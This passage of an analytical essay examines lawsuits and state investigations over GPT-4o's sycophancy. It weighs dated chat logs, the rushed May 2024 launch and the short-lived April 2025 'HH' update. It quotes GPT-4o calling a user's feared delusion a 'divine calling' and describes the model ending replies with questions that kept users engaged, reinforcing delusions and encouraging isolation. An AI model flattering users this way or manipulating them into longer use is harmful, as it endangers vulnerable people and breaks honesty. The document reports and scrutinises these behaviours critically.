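The complaints shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what newspapers and OpenAI had already published. They can't always confirm one another either. When Florida retells Adam Raine's story, for example, it quotes his parents' complaint.

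The chat logs are new evidence about the versions before HH. On 1 March 2025, Lines told GPT-4o he was worried that he was "in a crazy delusion". It replied that he was describing a powerful spiritual awakening, "possibly even a *divine calling*". OpenAI didn't release GG until 27 March, so he was probably using the January version. The exchange is much better evidence of an older fault than the strange emails that reached Altman that month, because it includes the exact words of both the user and the model.

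GPT-4o also ended many of its replies to Lines with a question that kept him talking, such as what he felt called to do next. The Model Behavior team later complained that HH was too eager to continue the conversation, but in the logs GPT-4o was already doing this at least several weeks before HH existed. HH may still have had a stronger tendency to do it. Lawyers chose these excerpts because they were alarming, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-4o talked to people this way.

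### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

The most dramatic passages about OpenAI's management concern GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, not the 2025 update. All three complaints allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google was about to present a new model, and moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May, a day before Google's event. OpenAI allegedly cut months of safety testing to one week, and Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. An employee later said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

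Even if the allegations about the 2024 decision are all true, they aren't evidence that engagement metrics drove the release of HH in 2025. The two are easy to confuse because both involve OpenAI overruling its own experts. But the alleged pressure in 2024 came from a rival's launch date, and nobody alleges that a return rate played any part. When OpenAI released HH, it had favourable results from users.

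The allegation that Altman shortened testing to beat Google is more relevant to the company-goal claim, since it describes OpenAI's priorities a year before HH. If it is true, commercial pressure had already outweighed caution at least once. But that pressure would have affected how long OpenAI tested a model, and there is no sign that it is also why OpenAI still had no sycophancy test a year later.

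Some of the sourcing is also weaker than it looks. Carrier's and Lines's lawyers write that a tester called the reduced testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but the Financial Times article they cite, from April 2025, quotes that person talking about a later model, o3. They also write that the launch of GPT-4o drove away Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and that Altman had "infuriated" him by rushing launches. Their source for that is a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o was released. Florida has better evidence that the testing was rushed. It quotes OpenAI's preparedness team admitting that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

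The complaints also use testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, a trial in spring 2026 over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking company. Sutskever testified about what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Both testified under oath and had worked closely with Altman, so they could describe how he treated safety reviews in general. But they had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, before it chose HH.

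### Which harms came before the update

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April 2025 and had withdrawn it by about 29 April. Several of the worst harms in the complaints came earlier, including a shooting at Florida State University (Florida's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suspect had asked ChatGPT about guns and about when the student union was busiest.

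| Event | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lines's suicide attempt | 28 March 2025 | 27 days before the release of HH began |
| Raine's death | 11 April 2025 | 13 days before |
| Shooting at Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | 7 days before |
| Carrier's death | 2 July 2025 | About nine weeks after the rollback |

The harms described in the three November suits that Florida retells happened after the rollback. Brooks's delusional conversations took place in May, Shamblin died in July, and Enneking died in August.

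Of the complaints from June 2026, Carrier's deals most directly with the April update. Her lawyers allege that the update "dialed up" GPT-4o's sycophancy, and that by the end of April the model's answers had become less objective and more servile. Their example is a conversation about her girlfriend's mother, who was angry with her, in which GPT-4o told Carrier, "that's on her." But the conversation was on 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH.

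Carrier could have been talking to HH only if she was in the small group of users who got it in OpenAI's A/B test before the release. The company presumably has records of which version answered her that day. Without them, it is far more likely that she was talking to GG.

HH could also have done lasting harm in its few days by making someone who already depended on ChatGPT more attached to it. Carrier's lawyers suggest something like this when they write that the model's new tone deepened her attachment. But neither they nor Lines's lawyers quote any message that they date to the days when HH was available, although Lines was using ChatGPT almost daily in April and May. The exchanges that seem most dangerous in Carrier's case are from June and July, after OpenAI had replaced HH with other versions.

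If the logs are accurate, these dates show that versions OpenAI considered normal sometimes endorsed delusions and encouraged isolation. That would make the training that shaped GPT-4o before April more important in explaining this behavior, and the decision to release HH less important.

Lines's logs could help separate the two. He probably used the January version, then GG, HH and GG again, within about two months. Researchers could score each reply for flattery without knowing its date, then check whether the scores rose on 24 April and fell after the rollback. His condition was changing over the same period, so his logs alone wouldn't settle much, but logs from a few hundred users would make a good comparison.

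### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI answered the Raine suit in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In these arguments, OpenAI disputed who was responsible for the death but did not address how it trained GPT-4o or chose which version to release.

In October 2026, OpenAI responded to new suits by eight states by saying that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company also pointed to its break reminders and safeguards for teenagers.

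The average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT is fair evidence that the typical teenager isn't addicted to it, but the plaintiffs are mostly concerned with unusual users. If 99% of teenagers spent 12 minutes a day on it and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

In its longer statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that "no system can be perfect" and promises more safeguards, but doesn't mention the April update. The company had little reason to discuss a version it withdrew within days, particularly while so many families were suing it.

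### The subpoena and the state suits

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for documents. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, says the topics include advertising, consumer health data, underage and elderly users, model specifications, "user engagement and retention mechanisms", and sycophancy. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the subpoena came from the New York attorney general's office and also covers how OpenAI encourages people to keep using its service.

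The subpoena is more promising than any of the complaints because it concerns retention as well as sycophancy. It could cover the A/B results for HH, depending on how it defines a retention mechanism and which dates it includes.

The subpoena isn't evidence of what those results show. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the same coalition had sent a warning letter to OpenAI and four other AI companies the previous December, so the attorneys general were already worried about the whole industry. They can also investigate for years without publishing what they receive.

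On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Texas sued the same month, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports the allegation that this design encouraged people to spend more time with ChatGPT.

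The states behind the eight lawsuits share the same lawyers, and their complaints have large passages in common, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This makes the complaints closer to one source than to eight on what drove the sycophancy. Many of the allegations also echo those that states had made against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The states therefore had a tested legal strategy and could sue without knowing anything new about OpenAI's internal decisions.

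### The state of discovery

No testimony, ruling or document from the Raine case appears to have made public the A/B results or the reasons for the release. Florida still relied on the original complaint when it described the case in June 2026, more than nine months after the case began. Carrier's lawyers quoted testimony given in *Musk v. Altman* only weeks earlier, so they were clearly following what came out in court and would very likely have cited an internal document about HH if one had been public.

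The Raine case may also be a poor way to get such documents. Adam Raine died before OpenAI released HH, so the company could object that records about HH are irrelevant to his death. His parents could reply that the records show how OpenAI generally weighed user metrics against safety. Carrier and Lines both seem to have used ChatGPT while HH was the default model, so their lawyers have a stronger reason to ask for those records.

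A verdict wouldn't necessarily settle whether engagement metrics drove the sycophancy either. Carrier's first claim is strict product liability, which lets a jury find a design defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whatever the company's reasons for choosing it. Motive matters more for her request for punitive damages, because her lawyers allege "conscious disregard" for users' safety. A settlement could end any of these cases before the records became public.

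The most useful records would be:

- the A/B results for HH and the rejected candidates, with thumbs data, side-by-side choices and return rates listed separately;
- the document or messages in which somebody approved the release, including any draft that explains why the testers' doubts didn't prevent it;
- the testers' report on HH, and the messages in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel with their dates;
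- the reward signals and weights for the January version, GG and HH, together with any discussion of why OpenAI added or increased them;
- the ChatGPT team's written goals for the first half of 2025, and any bonuses that depended on them;
- a log of which version each plaintiff's account was using on each day.

Someone would also have to ask the people who decided to release HH whether they would have done so without its higher return rate. Turley would be an obvious person to question under oath. His recollection might be self-serving after more than a year of lawsuits, but lawyers could compare it with what he and his colleagues wrote in April 2025.
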